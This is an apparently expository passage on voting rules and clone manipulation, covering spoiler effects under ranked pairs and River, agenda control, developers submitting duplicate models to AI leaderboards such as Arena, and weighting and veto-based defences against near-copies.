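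The proof that this always works is short if no two margins are equal. Suppose every voter ranks a decoy below x. River locks in x's defeat of the decoy first, since no margin is larger, and then skips every other defeat of the decoy. If the decoy beats some option z, every voter who ranks the decoy above z also ranks x above z, so River processes x over z before the decoy over z. If River locks in x over z, or if z already has a defeat, it skips the decoy's win over z. If it skips x over z because a chain of defeats leads from z to x, it also skips the decoy's win, which would complete a cycle through the same chain. River therefore never locks in a win for the decoy, so the decoy can't affect the other options.

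River also produces a simpler explanation of the result than ranked pairs. With m options it locks in m − 1 defeats, which form a tree with one path from the winner to every other option. Döring and colleagues illustrate this with the results of 14 American League baseball teams in 2004, where River keeps 13 defeats and ranked pairs keeps nearly all of them.

When margins are tied, River keeps this guarantee only if its tie-break considers x over z before the decoy over z. A tie-break based on a single voter's ranking, like the one Zavist and Tideman introduced for ranked pairs, does this because that voter also ranks x above the decoy. But as *Conquering the Multiverse* (2025) explains, any fixed tie-break that always leaves one winner treats some voters or some options unequally.

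A generator can also avoid the guarantee by adding an option that some voters like better than the original. River extends the protection to some additions that only a few voters prefer, but only if the original does at least as well as the addition against every other option, and its margin over the addition is the largest margin involving the addition. In the first election, c doesn't qualify because it beats b while a loses to b. River locks in a over c and c over b, skips b over a, and elects a, as the other rules do.

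River isn't immune to spoilers either. A five-option example that Holliday and Pacuit devised against ranked pairs shows this as well. The table lists its largest majority preferences in order:

| Majority preference | River without e | River with e |
|---|---|---|
| c over e | absent | locked in |
| e over b | absent | locked in |
| a over b | locked in | skipped, since b has a defeat |
| b over c | locked in | skipped, since it completes a cycle |
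| c over d | locked in | locked in |
| d over a | skipped, since it completes a cycle | locked in |
| Winner | a | c |

River skips all the smaller preferences, including a over e. Adding e therefore makes a lose, even though a beats e head to head and e doesn't win. Under Split Cycle, a still wins, but ties with c.

The special guarantees of Split Cycle and River therefore cover different additions, and both matter only if the majorities already form a cycle. A Condorcet winner stays the Condorcet winner after the addition of any newcomer that loses to it, which includes any newcomer that everyone ranks below an existing option. So when there is a Condorcet winner, ranked pairs and Schulze also resist both kinds of addition. To unseat a Condorcet winner under any of these four rules, a generator has to write an option that a majority prefers to it, as 67 of the 100 voters preferred c to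 b.

### Proposals voted on one after another

A generator has far more power if the group votes on its proposals one at a time instead of all on one ballot. Suppose x is the current policy in the election with x and x′. The generator first proposes z, which beats x by 57 to 43, then y, which beats z by 60 to 40, and finally x′, which beats y by 75 to 25. After three majority votes, the group has replaced x with x′, which every voter considers worse. On a single ballot, ranked pairs, Schulze, Split Cycle and River would never elect x′.

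Richard McKelvey's *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976) shows that such paths are the normal case when options vary in several ways. McKelvey treated policies as points in a space of at least two dimensions, such as the level of a tax and the share of it spent on schools. Each voter has an ideal point and prefers whatever is closer to it. Unless there is a point that no other beats, which almost never happens in such a space, a chain of majority votes leads from any point to any other. McKelvey's *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) shows that the result still holds for almost any two points under weaker assumptions. Voters' preferences need only be continuous, and no two voters may have the same preferences even within a small region.

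Using the theorem to control a vote takes more than these conditions. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, list the further assumptions:

- The person who sets the agenda knows every voter's preferences.
- Voters notice and act on even tiny differences between proposals.
- They vote for the better of the two proposals in front of them, without considering what comes next.
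- The first vote, not the last, involves the current policy.
- The agenda setter may make as many proposals as they like, however far apart.

Feld and colleagues also show that an agenda setter can easily move policy towards the centre of voters' opinions but can move it outwards only slowly. In two dimensions, they consider every line with no more than half of the voters' ideal points on either side, and take the smallest circle that touches all these lines. If the circle's radius is r, one vote can move policy at most 2r further from its centre. Moving policy from a distance of 10r to 30r therefore takes at least ten votes, and the proposals have to swing back and forth across the space. They expect the circle to be small in most electorates, so moving policy far from the centre would take many more proposals than a group would normally consider.

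Requiring the last vote to compare the surviving proposal with the current policy, as parliaments in the English-speaking world normally do, removes most of this power. The agenda setter can then achieve only what a majority prefers to the current policy. In the example, x′ would lose that vote by 100 to 0, but z would still win it.

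## Submitted copies in public rankings of AI models

On Arena, a website formerly known as LMArena and Chatbot Arena, anyone can type a request and get answers from two anonymous AI models. The user picks the better answer, and the site combines millions of these choices into a public ranking. Developers have a stake in the result because customers and investors take the ranking seriously, and a developer can enter several versions of one model. In this vote, the models are the options and the developers are the generators.

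No user ranks all the models, so the site combines scattered comparisons into a single order using a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model gives each option x a score R(x). It assumes that x beats y with probability

e^R(x) / (e^R(x) + e^R(y)).

The probability that one model beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. Models with equal scores each win half the time, and a larger lead brings the higher-scoring model's probability of winning closer to 100%. The site finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, then lists the models from highest score to lowest. This method accounts for the strength of each model's opponents and does not require every pair to meet.

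Arena scales its scores so that typical values are above 1,000. On the usual version of this scale, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, and a 17-point lead means winning 52.4% of the time. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) report that the top model had a 58% win rate against the model in 20th place. That corresponds to a lead of about 56 points, so neighbours in the top 20 were about three points apart on average.

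### Why the fitted order is a Borda order

When the scores fit the votes as well as possible, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Suppose every pair of models has received the same number of votes, and x has a higher fitted score than y. Then x is predicted to win more votes than y against each of the other models, and more than half of the votes between x and y. So x has more predicted wins than y in total, and therefore more actual wins.

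The fitted order thus matches the order by average share of votes won against the other models. This is also the Borda order, because a Borda score counts how often voters prefer an option to each of the others.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this result for chatbot training, where developers fit the same model to people's judgements of answers. The result holds even when the judgements depend on something missing from the data, such as who made them. Their proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a score for each option that can vary freely. Hays and colleagues show that the result holds with any amount of data, as long as every pair has the same number of votes.

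Arena doesn't meet this last condition directly, since it shows models with high or uncertain scores more often. According to LMArena's September 2025 policy, the site reweights the votes to correct for this. The match with Borda is exact only if the correction gives every pair equal weight.

A small example shows what the Borda order can do when users' tastes differ:

| Comparison | Share of votes for the winner |
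|---|---|
| b beats a | 52% |
| a beats c | 70% |
| b beats c | 60% |

With only a and b in the ranking, b comes first. Once c enters, a wins 59% of its votes on average and b wins 56%, so a comes first. The fitted scores now predict that a beats b 52% of the time, although users chose b over a 52% of the time. Each further copy of c adds 10 percentage points to a's total lead, as the formula for copying a third option under Borda predicts.

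This reversal can't happen in the long run if users' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. An AI model with a higher score then does better against every possible newcomer, so new entries can only add to its lead in total wins. Only chance can put a weaker model ahead. A copy can therefore help its developer either through luck, when there are few votes, or through the Borda count, when users want different things.

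### Two identical entries

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues tested the role of luck on the live site. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model made by Cohere, without telling the site they were identical. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The researchers also submitted two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B that did well on different tests. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes in the ranking, as the paper discloses.

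The scores of the two identical copies can differ only by chance. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 21 points either way. If these are 95% intervals, chance would produce a gap of 17 points or more about one time in four. Chance would much less often produce a gap as large as the 38 points between the two larger models, but those models really were different.

LMArena similarly argues in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gap between the identical copies is within the expected noise, because their confidence intervals overlap. This is correct, but a developer can still benefit from the noise because the site lists the models in order. With a margin of error of 21 points, the better of two identical copies will on average score about six points above its true level. Where neighbouring models are three points apart, that could raise it a couple of places.

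Singh and colleagues were more concerned about private testing, in which a developer tests many unreleased variants on the site and publishes only the best. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before the release of Llama 4. They also simulated the gain from such testing, but their figures are inconsistent. A summary gives about 100 points for ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 points for twenty.

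LMArena objected that these numbers depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about six points, so the best of 50 identical entries would average about 14 points too high. A much larger gain would require variants that differ in quality, and the developer would then be publishing a better model. LMArena thinks it is good if the site helps developers find their best model.

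The platform also says that the gain from luck falls to zero as new votes come in. This holds when a developer picks one variant and withdraws the rest, because the choice doesn't affect later votes. It holds less well if all the copies stay in the public ranking. Whichever copy is luckiest at the moment then represents the developer, and the advantage disappears only when every copy has enough votes.

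### When an extra copy pays

Hays and colleagues study this second situation, in which every entry is public. In their model, each developer has a fixed set of distinct models and decides how many copies of each to submit. The site can't tell which entries are copies. Each pair of entries receives the same number of votes, and users choose exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. These assumptions favour the current ranking method because they rule out the disagreements between users that the Borda count can distort.

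In the model, developers care about coming first, either overall or on a narrower leaderboard such as the one for AI models with freely available weights. This explains why a company might enter an AI model that has no chance of leading the main ranking.

An extra copy gives the developer another random draw of votes, which Hays and colleagues call the "lottery ticket" effect. The copy also becomes a new opponent for every other entry, including the original. This "new competitor" effect can help or hurt. For instance, a strong copy takes wins from every other entry. Hays and colleagues prove that the new competitor effect becomes small when there are many models and many votes per pair.

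The main theorem gives conditions under which the benefit of the extra draw outweighs any harm from the new opponent. The developer must care about leaderboards where the model has a real chance of coming first and where there is also a real chance that none of the developer's models does. If these chances and the importance of those leaderboards stay above any fixed minimum, one more copy helps the developer once there are enough models and enough votes per pair.

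The theorem is about luck, but it requires many votes to make the new competitor effect small. Its condition on the chances ensures that the outcome is still uncertain. If one model is clearly better than the rest, more votes will eventually make its victory almost certain, so the condition fails and submitting a copy can gain little.

Submitting copies can greatly raise a developer's chance of coming first when models are equally good. If ten developers each enter one model, each has a 10% chance. If one of them enters two copies while the others enter one each, its chance rises to 18%, and with ten copies it rises to 53%.

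Hays and colleagues also simulated votes based on Arena's rankings of 1 January 2026. They treated the published scores as the models' true quality and gave each pair of models as many votes as pairs in the real ranking had on average. They then added one to five copies of a model and recorded how far its highest-ranked copy rose.

Some models rose seven places or more with a single copy. Each further copy also helped, but somewhat less. The largest gains were in specialised rankings such as coding, expert questions and conversations with several turns, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair. The general text ranking had more votes per pair, and copies helped much less there.

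The models that gained most were ranked close to many others with similar scores, so a few lucky points could move them up several places. Those at the very top and bottom gained almost nothing. For example, a model that never falls below third place can't rise by more than two places.

The simulations gave each copy its own full set of votes. On a real site, the copies would probably take votes away from other models, which would make all the scores less certain.

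### Asking developers to rank their own models

Hays and colleagues propose a mechanism called You-Rank-We-Rank, which doesn't need to detect copies. It works in three steps:

1. Each developer submits a ranking of its own entries.
2. The site fits Bradley-Terry scores to the votes as usual.
3. The site lowers each entry's score to the lowest score among that entry and those its developer ranked above it.

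Suppose a developer had entered the two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B and had to rank one above the other before seeing their scores. If the copy it ranked first scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, both scores would stand. If the scores were reversed, the site would lower the second copy's score to 1,052. In both cases, the developer's best score would be that of the copy it ranked first, so entering a second copy would not help.

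The guarantee is approximate, because a copy is still a new competitor. Whatever rankings the developers submit, a developer does nearly as well by entering each distinct model once as by entering any other number of copies. The most a developer could lose by entering each model once shrinks towards zero as the number of models and the number of votes per pair grow. In the simulations, copying gained almost nothing on average under this mechanism, though some models still rose by up to about two places.

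Developers' rankings can also make the scores more accurate. If every developer ranks its models correctly, the largest error in any score can't increase. In the simulations, the final order was usually closer to the true order than under the current method, unless developers' rankings were very inaccurate.

However, a developer may have a reason to misreport its ranking. Suppose it has a closed model and a slightly weaker open one, and can realistically hope to win only the leaderboard for open models. If it truthfully ranks the closed model first, an unlucky score for that model will pull the open one down too, so it does better to rank the open model first.

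Hays and colleagues suggest applying the correction separately on each leaderboard. A developer that enters one copy of each model then has no reason to misreport, but two models may appear in a different order on different leaderboards. Another version ignores the developer's ranking when there are enough votes to separate two models clearly, which limits the damage if that ranking is wrong.

The mechanism also assumes that developers submit all their entries before the votes come in. On a site that accepts new models at any time, a developer could enter a copy, wait for its score and then enter another, ranking the newest one first each time. The developer could stop as soon as a copy scored high by chance. Hays and colleagues point out this weakness and leave it for future work.

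### Copies of a third model

The developer in these simulations copies its own model to get a lucky score. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) instead study "strategic nomination", which means adding copies of a third model to help a chosen target. Using about 100,000 recorded votes on 55 models from LMArena, they searched for the third model that would help each target most, added up to ten copies of it and refitted the scores.

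Targets usually rose by one to seven places. The largest gain was 15 places, from 19th to 4th. As in the simulations by Hays and colleagues, models that scored just below a cluster of others were among the easiest to move.

The Borda shift formula explains why this works. The best model to copy is one that the target beats more often than its rivals do. If all pairs had equal numbers of votes, adding ten copies of such a model would raise its share of the target's opponents from 1 in 54 to 11 in 64. If the target's win rate against that model is 10 percentage points higher than a rival's, the copies let the target overtake the rival even if the rival's average win rate was up to 1.85 points higher. Near the middle of the ranking, that gap equals about 13 points on Arena's scale.

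Some of the reported gains are probably also due to luck. With 100,000 votes on 55 models, each pair has only 67 votes on average. A difference of 10 percentage points between two models' results against a third could easily arise by chance, and the search picks the most favourable case for each target. Fleisig and colleagues assumed that a copy would perform exactly as the original had, so any luck in the original's record was repeated up to ten times. Real copies would collect new votes, so the part of the gain due to luck would mostly disappear.

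Fleisig and colleagues also varied the dataset from a quarter to twice its original size. The largest gain grew slightly as the dataset did. But they made the larger datasets by drawing repeatedly from the same 100,000 votes, so any chance patterns in those votes remained. The theory is better evidence that this kind of manipulation can keep working as votes accumulate. If users really do prefer the target to the third model more often than they prefer the rival to the third model, new votes will show the same difference, and copies will keep giving it extra weight.

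The two causes therefore call for different remedies:

| | Chance | Borda weighting |
|---|---|---|
| When it matters | there are few votes per pair | users' tastes differ in ways that one score can't express |
| What a developer would copy | its own competitive model | a model that the target beats more often than its rivals do |
| Four times as many votes | the typical error in each score halves | the effect remains |
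| Developers rank their own models | almost no gain is left | the effect remains |

The last entry follows from how You-Rank-We-Rank works, although Hays and colleagues didn't test it. A developer can enter slightly worse versions of its model and truthfully rank the original first. The site never lowers the score of a developer's first choice, so the original keeps everything it gains from the decoys. The guarantee doesn't cover this case because it assumes users' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

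Fleisig and colleagues propose a different defence, giving more weight to wins by models that already do well. At their preferred setting, this cuts the largest possible gain from 15 places to eight, but slightly raises the average of the best gains, from 2.74 places to 2.81. At full strength, it raises that average to 4.39. The method therefore limits the most extreme gains but doesn't make small ones harder.

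Ordinary entries can affect other models in the same way. Fleisig and colleagues removed whole families of models from the data and found that including a family could move another model one to four places up or down. The other Gemma models, for example, raised one version of Gemma 2 two places. Removing the same number of votes at random explained some of these changes but not all.

### Whether developers have gained this way

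None of this proves that a developer has gained rank by submitting copies. Hays and colleagues used simulated votes, and Fleisig and colleagues recounted old ones, deciding for ethical reasons not to try their method on a live ranking. Singh and colleagues ran a live test, but with only two pairs of models. Meta tested 27 variants, but Singh and colleagues had no access to the variants' final scores. It isn't known how much Meta gained from choosing among them, or how much of any gain was luck.

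Arena's September 2025 policy lets every developer test several variants before release, as far as capacity permits. If a tested model is then released, its score counts as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The April 2026 version of the policy kept both provisions.

A ranking may also list near-duplicates for good reasons. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* for October 2026 includes claude-opus-5.5-max and claude-opus-5.5-high, which are the same model at two settings. Separate entries help people choose a setting. But if both are in the same ranking, a rival that does unusually well against this model benefits twice, even though nobody meant to influence the result.

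## Weighting similar options and limiting entry

An organiser can list two settings of one AI model in a ranking without counting that model twice by giving each group of similar options one unit of weight, split among its members. Each of the two settings then counts as half an opponent. Weights, entry limits, fees and merging duplicates all apply to the list of options and require someone to decide which options are similar or how many may enter, whereas ranked pairs and Schulze need only the ballots.

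### Borda with shared weights

In a weighted Borda count, an option gets points against each opponent equal to the share of voters who prefer it to that opponent, multiplied by the opponent's weight. It also gets half its own weight, as if it had tied with itself.

Suppose a share p of the voters prefer a to b, and a generator replaces a with K copies that all voters rank in the same order. Each copy has weight 1/K and b has weight 1. The top copy earns p from b, (K − 1)/K from the other copies and 1/(2K) from itself. Option b earns 1 − p from all the copies together and 1/2 from itself. The top copy therefore wins when

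p + 1 − 1/(2K) > 3/2 − p, which is the same as p > 1/4 + 1/(4K).

| Copies of a, counting the original | Support a needs with weights | Support a needs without weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 30% | 16.7% |
| 10 | 27.5% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 25.25% | 1% |

Without weights, the threshold falls towards zero. Weights keep it at a quarter or higher, because an option can earn at most one unit from its own family and would have earned half a unit alone. Weights therefore limit teaming but don't end it, and ten copies still let an option with 28% support beat one with 72%. The extra half unit matters less when the ballot has more families, and with ten families it adds at most five percentage points to an option's average result.

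The half credit is essential because without it, b would get nothing from its own unit, while the top copy of a would get nearly all of a's unit. The threshold would then be 1/(2K), or 5% with ten copies, which is worse than having no weights.

Weights stop a generator from helping option a by copying a third option, c. Five copies of c have the same total weight as one, and a scores the same against every copy, as does b. Copying a also gains nothing if voters split evenly on how to rank the copies, because each copy then earns half a unit from its family, as a single option would.

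### Robustness to approximate clones

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang's *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* applies such weights to chatbot training, where people choose between pairs of answers and developers turn those choices into scores. The standard method fits Bradley-Terry scores with a small penalty on large scores, so it again ranks the answers in Borda order when every pair has equal weight.

In their model, each answer is a point in a space of features, and a near-copy is a point close to an existing one. A method is robust to approximate clones if, for every list of answers and every tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that adding an answer within ε of an existing one changes no existing score by more than δ and gives the two similar answers scores within δ of each other. The definition applies only when the data are representative, meaning that the recorded share of wins for each pair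 equals the true share.

The standard method fails even when the copy is exact. The proof uses three types of people, who make up 40%, 30% and 30% of the population and rank the options a, b, c; c, a, b; and b, c, a respectively. Their choices are slightly random, which gives these results:

| Option | Wins against a | Wins against b | Wins against c | Total | Total with a second copy of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
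| a | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| b | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| c | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 1.91 |

Adding a copy of c puts b ahead of a, so the score of a or b, or both, must have changed by a fixed amount, no matter how closely the copy resembles c. If the two copies of c share one unit, the totals stay at 1.59, 1.50 and 1.41.

Procaccia and colleagues set the weights by geometry. They choose a region S that represents all possible answers, and an answer's weight is the share of S that lies closer to it than to any other answer on the list. In their example, S is a square with sides of length 1, and the answers are at three of its corners:

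| Answer | Weight before | Weight after a near-copy enters |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1), the near-copy | – | 0.395 |

The near-copy takes most of its weight from the answer it resembles. The method then multiplies each comparison by the weights of its two answers before fitting the scores.

The proof that this is robust has three steps. The first gives the original answer the combined weight of itself and the copy, which changes every weight only slightly if the two are close. The second splits that weight between the original and a copy with identical results, which doesn't change the scores. The third replaces those identical results with the copy's real ones, which are nearly the same under the assumption that each person gives similar scores to similar answers. The total change in the scores shrinks in proportion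 to the square root of the distance between the two answers.

This assumption rules out the decoys that get past the weights in the Borda example. If voters barely care about the difference between two answers, the original beats its copy only slightly more than half the time. But if a generator makes the copy by adding one clumsy sentence that everybody dislikes, the two texts are close in wording and yet all voters rank the original above the copy. The guarantee also doesn't fix the distance ε, which depends on the list of answers and may shrink as a generator adds more.

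### An experiment with descriptions of Paris

Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on answers to the request "Describe Paris". A language model, gpt-4o-mini, wrote short descriptions that focused on food, art or romance, and also simulated the people who chose between them. Of these people, 40% ranked the topics romance, art, food; 30% ranked them food, romance, art; and 30% ranked them art, food, romance. This is the population from the proof, with romance as a, art as b and food as c.

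They collected 1,000 comparisons in which each description's topic was drawn at random from the three. For a second set of 1,000, they added "restaurants" as a fourth topic, which raised the share of descriptions about food from a third to a half. They then trained a small neural network on each set and averaged the results of 20 runs. With the standard method, romance had the highest average score in the first set and art in the second. With weights, the averages stayed roughly the same and romance came first both times.

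The experiment shows that the effect still occurs in real text, where each description appears in only one comparison and near-copies differ in wording. The population was designed to produce the effect, so the experiment can't show how common it is, a limitation stated in the paper.

The result also depends on S. In the main test, S was a cube in a 1,500-dimensional space, much of which may correspond to no sensible description of Paris. The researchers also tried a region closer to the actual texts, and romance again came first in both sets.

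Two choices of the region S won't always agree so closely. Suppose three plans would spend €20,000, €50,000 and €60,000 on a park. If S runs from zero to €100,000, their weights are 35%, 20% and 45%. If it runs to €200,000, the weights are 17.5%, 10% and 72.5%, so results against the €60,000 plan count for far more. Whoever sets the upper limit can raise it to help the plan that does best against the €60,000 one. A generator can also exploit the weighting by entering an option that its favourite beats more often than the rival does, and placing it in an empty part of S, where it gets a large weight.

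### Fair shares for near-copies

In the square, the original and its near-copy get very different weights, 0.025 and 0.395. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, object to this inequality and also show that the weights can jump when two options coincide. They focus mainly on benchmarks that combine several tests of AI models, where the tests act as voters and adding near-copies of one test favours the models that do well on it. The mathematics of sharing weight is the same for tests and options.

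Exact sharing can conflict with fairness. Suppose one option stands alone and three near-copies form a cluster, so each side should get half the weight. If the three are equally far apart, each gets a sixth. If two of them are much closer to each other than to the third, those two get an eighth each and the third gets a quarter. If the whole cluster then shrinks without changing shape, the three options become practically identical, but the third still has twice the weight of each of the other two.

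Berriaud and Wattenhofer therefore give up exact sharing and require only that adding a near-copy leave the weights of distant options almost unchanged. They draw a ball of radius r around every option. They assign one vote to each point inside at least one ball and split it equally among the options whose balls contain that point. An option's weight is its share of all these votes.

When two near-copies and a third option far from both lie on a line, the copies' combined share of the total weight depends on the distance between them. It is 50% if they coincide, 51% at a tenth of a radius apart, 60% at one radius, and 67% at two radii or more, the same as for two unrelated options. A generator would therefore try to write variants that are at least two radii apart by the organiser's measure but that voters still treat as the same.

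This is easier in a space with many dimensions, because the overlap between balls shrinks much faster with distance. With 1,500 dimensions, as in the Paris experiment, the balls around two texts a tenth of a radius apart share only about 5% of their volume, so the texts count almost as two. For an overlap of 90%, the radius would have to be about 150 times the distance between the texts, so an organiser can't simply use the largest distance at which two texts seem alike as the radius.

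A computer can estimate the weights by picking random points in each ball and counting how many balls contain each point. The points needed per option grow roughly with the square of the number of options but not with the number of dimensions. Choosing the distance measure is harder, and Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave it to the user. A measure based on shared words would treat two rules that differ only by the word "not" as near-copies, and might treat a thorough paraphrase as a new option.

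### Common ground and the right to veto

In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) judge each statement against a fixed probability distribution over everything that might have been written, such as the output of a language model for a given prompt, instead of weighting the entries by comparing them with one another. This gives every group of voters veto power in proportion to its size.

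A group T of the n voters blocks a statement if there is a set B of other statements that every member of T prefers to it, and

the probability of B > 1 − |T|/n + ε,

where ε is a small allowance for error. If ε is zero, 30% of the voters can block a statement when they all prefer more than 70% of the distribution to it. The statements that no group can block form the ε-proportional veto core, which extends a concept that Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. For any positive ε, the core contains at least a share ε of the distribution, so it is never empty.

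Entering a hundred copies of a statement changes neither the distribution nor anyone's ranking of existing statements, so it can't change which of them are blocked, and each copy passes or fails on its own. But several entries may pass, and Chooi and colleagues suggest using Borda scores to choose among them. If the organiser calculates those scores from the submitted list, copies can still affect the result.

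To find a suitable statement without knowing the whole distribution, they use a simple algorithm:

1. Draw a number of statements at random from the distribution.
2. Pick a voter at random and delete the remaining statement that this voter likes least.
3. Repeat the second step until one statement is left.

No group can block the winner within the sample. Suppose the algorithm draws 100 statements and a group makes 30 of the 99 deletions. Each voter in the group considered the statements they deleted worse than the winner, so the group's members can't all prefer any of those 30 to the winner. Excluding those 30 and the winner itself leaves at most 69 statements that they could all prefer, too few to block the winner. The rest of the proof shows that a large enough sample represents the full population and distribution.

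The number of statements needed doesn't depend on the size of the electorate. For ε = 0.1 and a 95% chance of success, the formula requires about 10,800 statements and almost as many deletions. About 30 random statements would include one from the core with the same probability, but identifying it is harder. Chooi and colleagues prove that any method needs a number of draws that grows with 1/ε².

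### Simulated votes on political statements

Much smaller samples did well in their experiment. For each of six political topics, a language model wrote 100 statements from the perspectives of 100 invented people and ranked them as 100 such people would. Several voting rules then each chose a winner using only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements. The researchers measured the smallest ε at which each winner belonged to the core of the full group, so lower figures are better. The table gives the averages for the three most polarising topics.

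| Rule | Abortion | Electoral College | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto rule | 0.08% | 0.00% | 0.03% |
| Borda | 0.75% | 0.23% | 0.05% |
| Schulze | 1.08% | 0.40% | 0.30% |
| Instant runoff | 2.03% | 2.33% | 0.63% |
| Plurality | 8.65% | 4.60% | 1.58% |
| Random statement | 6.09% | 1.08% | 0.82% |

The veto rule here is closely related to the algorithm above. It was designed to meet the condition that the experiment measured, so its lead is unsurprising. Plurality did worse than a random choice on all six topics, probably because a statement can be a few people's favourite and still rank low with many others. No generator in the experiment entered copies, so the case that the method resists them rests on the definition.

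### Who chooses the distribution

The distribution can decide the result as much as the votes do. Suppose there are two kinds of statement, A and B, and every voter prefers every statement of one kind to every statement of the other. With ε at zero, A's supporters can block every B statement if their share of the voters plus A's share of the distribution exceeds 100%. So if 40% of voters prefer A and the language model produces A 70% of the time, only A statements remain. Outsiders gain nothing by submitting copies, but whoever writes the model's prompt can achieve the same effect as flooding the ballot.

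Chooi and colleagues say the distribution must be broadly acceptable to the voters. They suggest taking it from a language model that has had no later training in how to behave, a model trained for this purpose, or, as in their experiment, statements written from the perspective of randomly chosen voters.

Another of their tests shows why a model's usual output may be a poor standard. They repeated the votes with only conservative personas, gave the model only the topic of abortion, and asked it to write a common-ground statement. Its statements had an average ε of 28%, compared with 18% for a random statement from the list and 0.13% for the veto rule's choice. Telling the model about the 20 sampled voters lowered its average to 11%. If such a model supplied the distribution without being told about the electorate, this group would be judged against statements that many of its members disliked.

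### Limits and fees

A limit on entries is simpler than a similarity measure. But one or two decoys are often enough to steer a vote under plurality and Borda, so a limit of three entries per person stops only large-scale copying. The limit also depends on knowing who is behind each entry, because someone with ten accounts could otherwise enter 30 options. The proposal that developers rank their own models depends on the same knowledge.

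A cap on the total number of options can help a generator that submits many drafts. If an organiser accepts the first 20 drafts, a generator can fill the ballot by submitting 20 before anyone else does. Drawing 20 at random from 1,000 submissions would still give a generator that wrote 900 of them 18 places on average.

Entry fees make copies more expensive, but they tend to drive out honest entrants first. Suppose a plurality vote awards a grant of €50,000, and two decoys would make a generator's project win for certain. The fee would have to exceed €25,000 per entry to make the decoys unprofitable. A local club with one good project and a one in ten chance of winning would lose money on average at any fee above €5,000.

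Refundable deposits have a similar fault. Many elections return the deposit to candidates who get more than a set share of the vote. If three copies divide 70% of the vote equally, each gets about 23% and their sponsors get their deposits back, while the sponsor of an unusual idea with 4% support forfeits the deposit.

An organiser can instead require each option to have a minimum number of supporters before it enters the ballot. If each voter may endorse only one option and an option needs endorsements from 5% of voters, the ballot can't have more than 20 options. But votes can then split at the endorsement stage. Three similar drafts with 4% each would all fail, although 12% of voters want something like them. If voters may endorse as many options as they like, a generator with the support of 5% of voters can get any number of copies onto the ballot. By setting the threshold, the organiser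 also decides how much support a minority's idea needs before other voters see it.

### Merging duplicates

Merging exact duplicates is safe if the organiser combines their votes, and Procaccia and colleagues note that this is enough to make the standard method independent of exact clones. It doesn't work for near-copies, because the organiser has to set a threshold for how similar two drafts must be to count as one option. A tiny edit can move a pair of drafts across that threshold and change the result. Tideman's objection to first searching the ballots for clones also applies to searching the texts.

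Merging can also go wrong when similar options form a chain. Suppose an organiser merges any two budget plans that differ by no more than €1,000. A generator could then eliminate the choice between €10,000 and €20,000 by entering nine plans in between, one at each thousand. Each plan would be merged with its neighbours, so all 11 would become one. Requiring every pair in a merged group to be similar prevents this, but a plan may then fit into two groups, and the organiser has to choose between them.

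Merging similar options also requires someone to decide which text to keep. If an organiser merges the charter drafts that say "shall" and "should", the organiser chooses the word instead of letting the voters choose it. A second vote within the merged group gives that choice back to the voters. Weights avoid the problem because every draft stays on the ballot and can still win.

### When repetition carries information

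Repetition can show what people want, but all these protections discount it as noise. If 60 residents independently propose a playground and one proposes a statue, the 60 proposals are evidence of demand. That evidence is lost when a method gives each kind of idea one unit of weight.

Chooi and colleagues use an example to argue against independence of clones. Suppose a language model writes 99 neutral statements that voters consider interchangeable and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult, the Schulze method elects it, as it would if there were only one neutral statement. Under their veto condition, with ε at zero, any group of more than 1% of voters can block the insult if its members prefer the neutral statements, which make up 99% of the distribution.

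The example is a persuasive argument for protecting minorities, but a weaker one for counting copies. The insult loses because the veto condition gives small groups power, and this power depends on how often the model writes neutral statements. If the model wrote insults 99% of the time, people who enjoy them would have the same power.

The argument also doesn't support an ordinary Borda count or the standard way of fitting scores. In the experiment with descriptions of Paris, extra texts about food helped art rather than making food win, because more people preferred art to food than preferred romance to food. This effect has little to do with how many people want to read about food.

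Repetition is more useful when votes are scarce or reveal too little. Procaccia and colleagues don't require scores to stay fixed in small datasets, because comparisons involving a copy also provide new evidence about the original. They also prove that strength of feeling can't always be recovered from votes. In one population, everyone chooses b over a two times out of three. In another, half the people almost always choose b and the other half choose a about two times out of three. Option a wins a third of the votes in both. People with strong feelings may be more likely to write a proposal, so the number of separate authors could help distinguish such populations.

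Once a generator can write proposals with almost no effort, the number of proposals can't show how much support an idea has. An organiser who wants to use repetition as evidence has to count people instead. One way is to let each resident submit a single idea, group the ideas, and publish the number of residents behind each group next to the ballot. The 60 playground proposals then count as 60 people, but a resident who writes 60 paraphrases still counts only once. The organiser still has to verify identities and decide whether a skate park belongs with the playgrounds.
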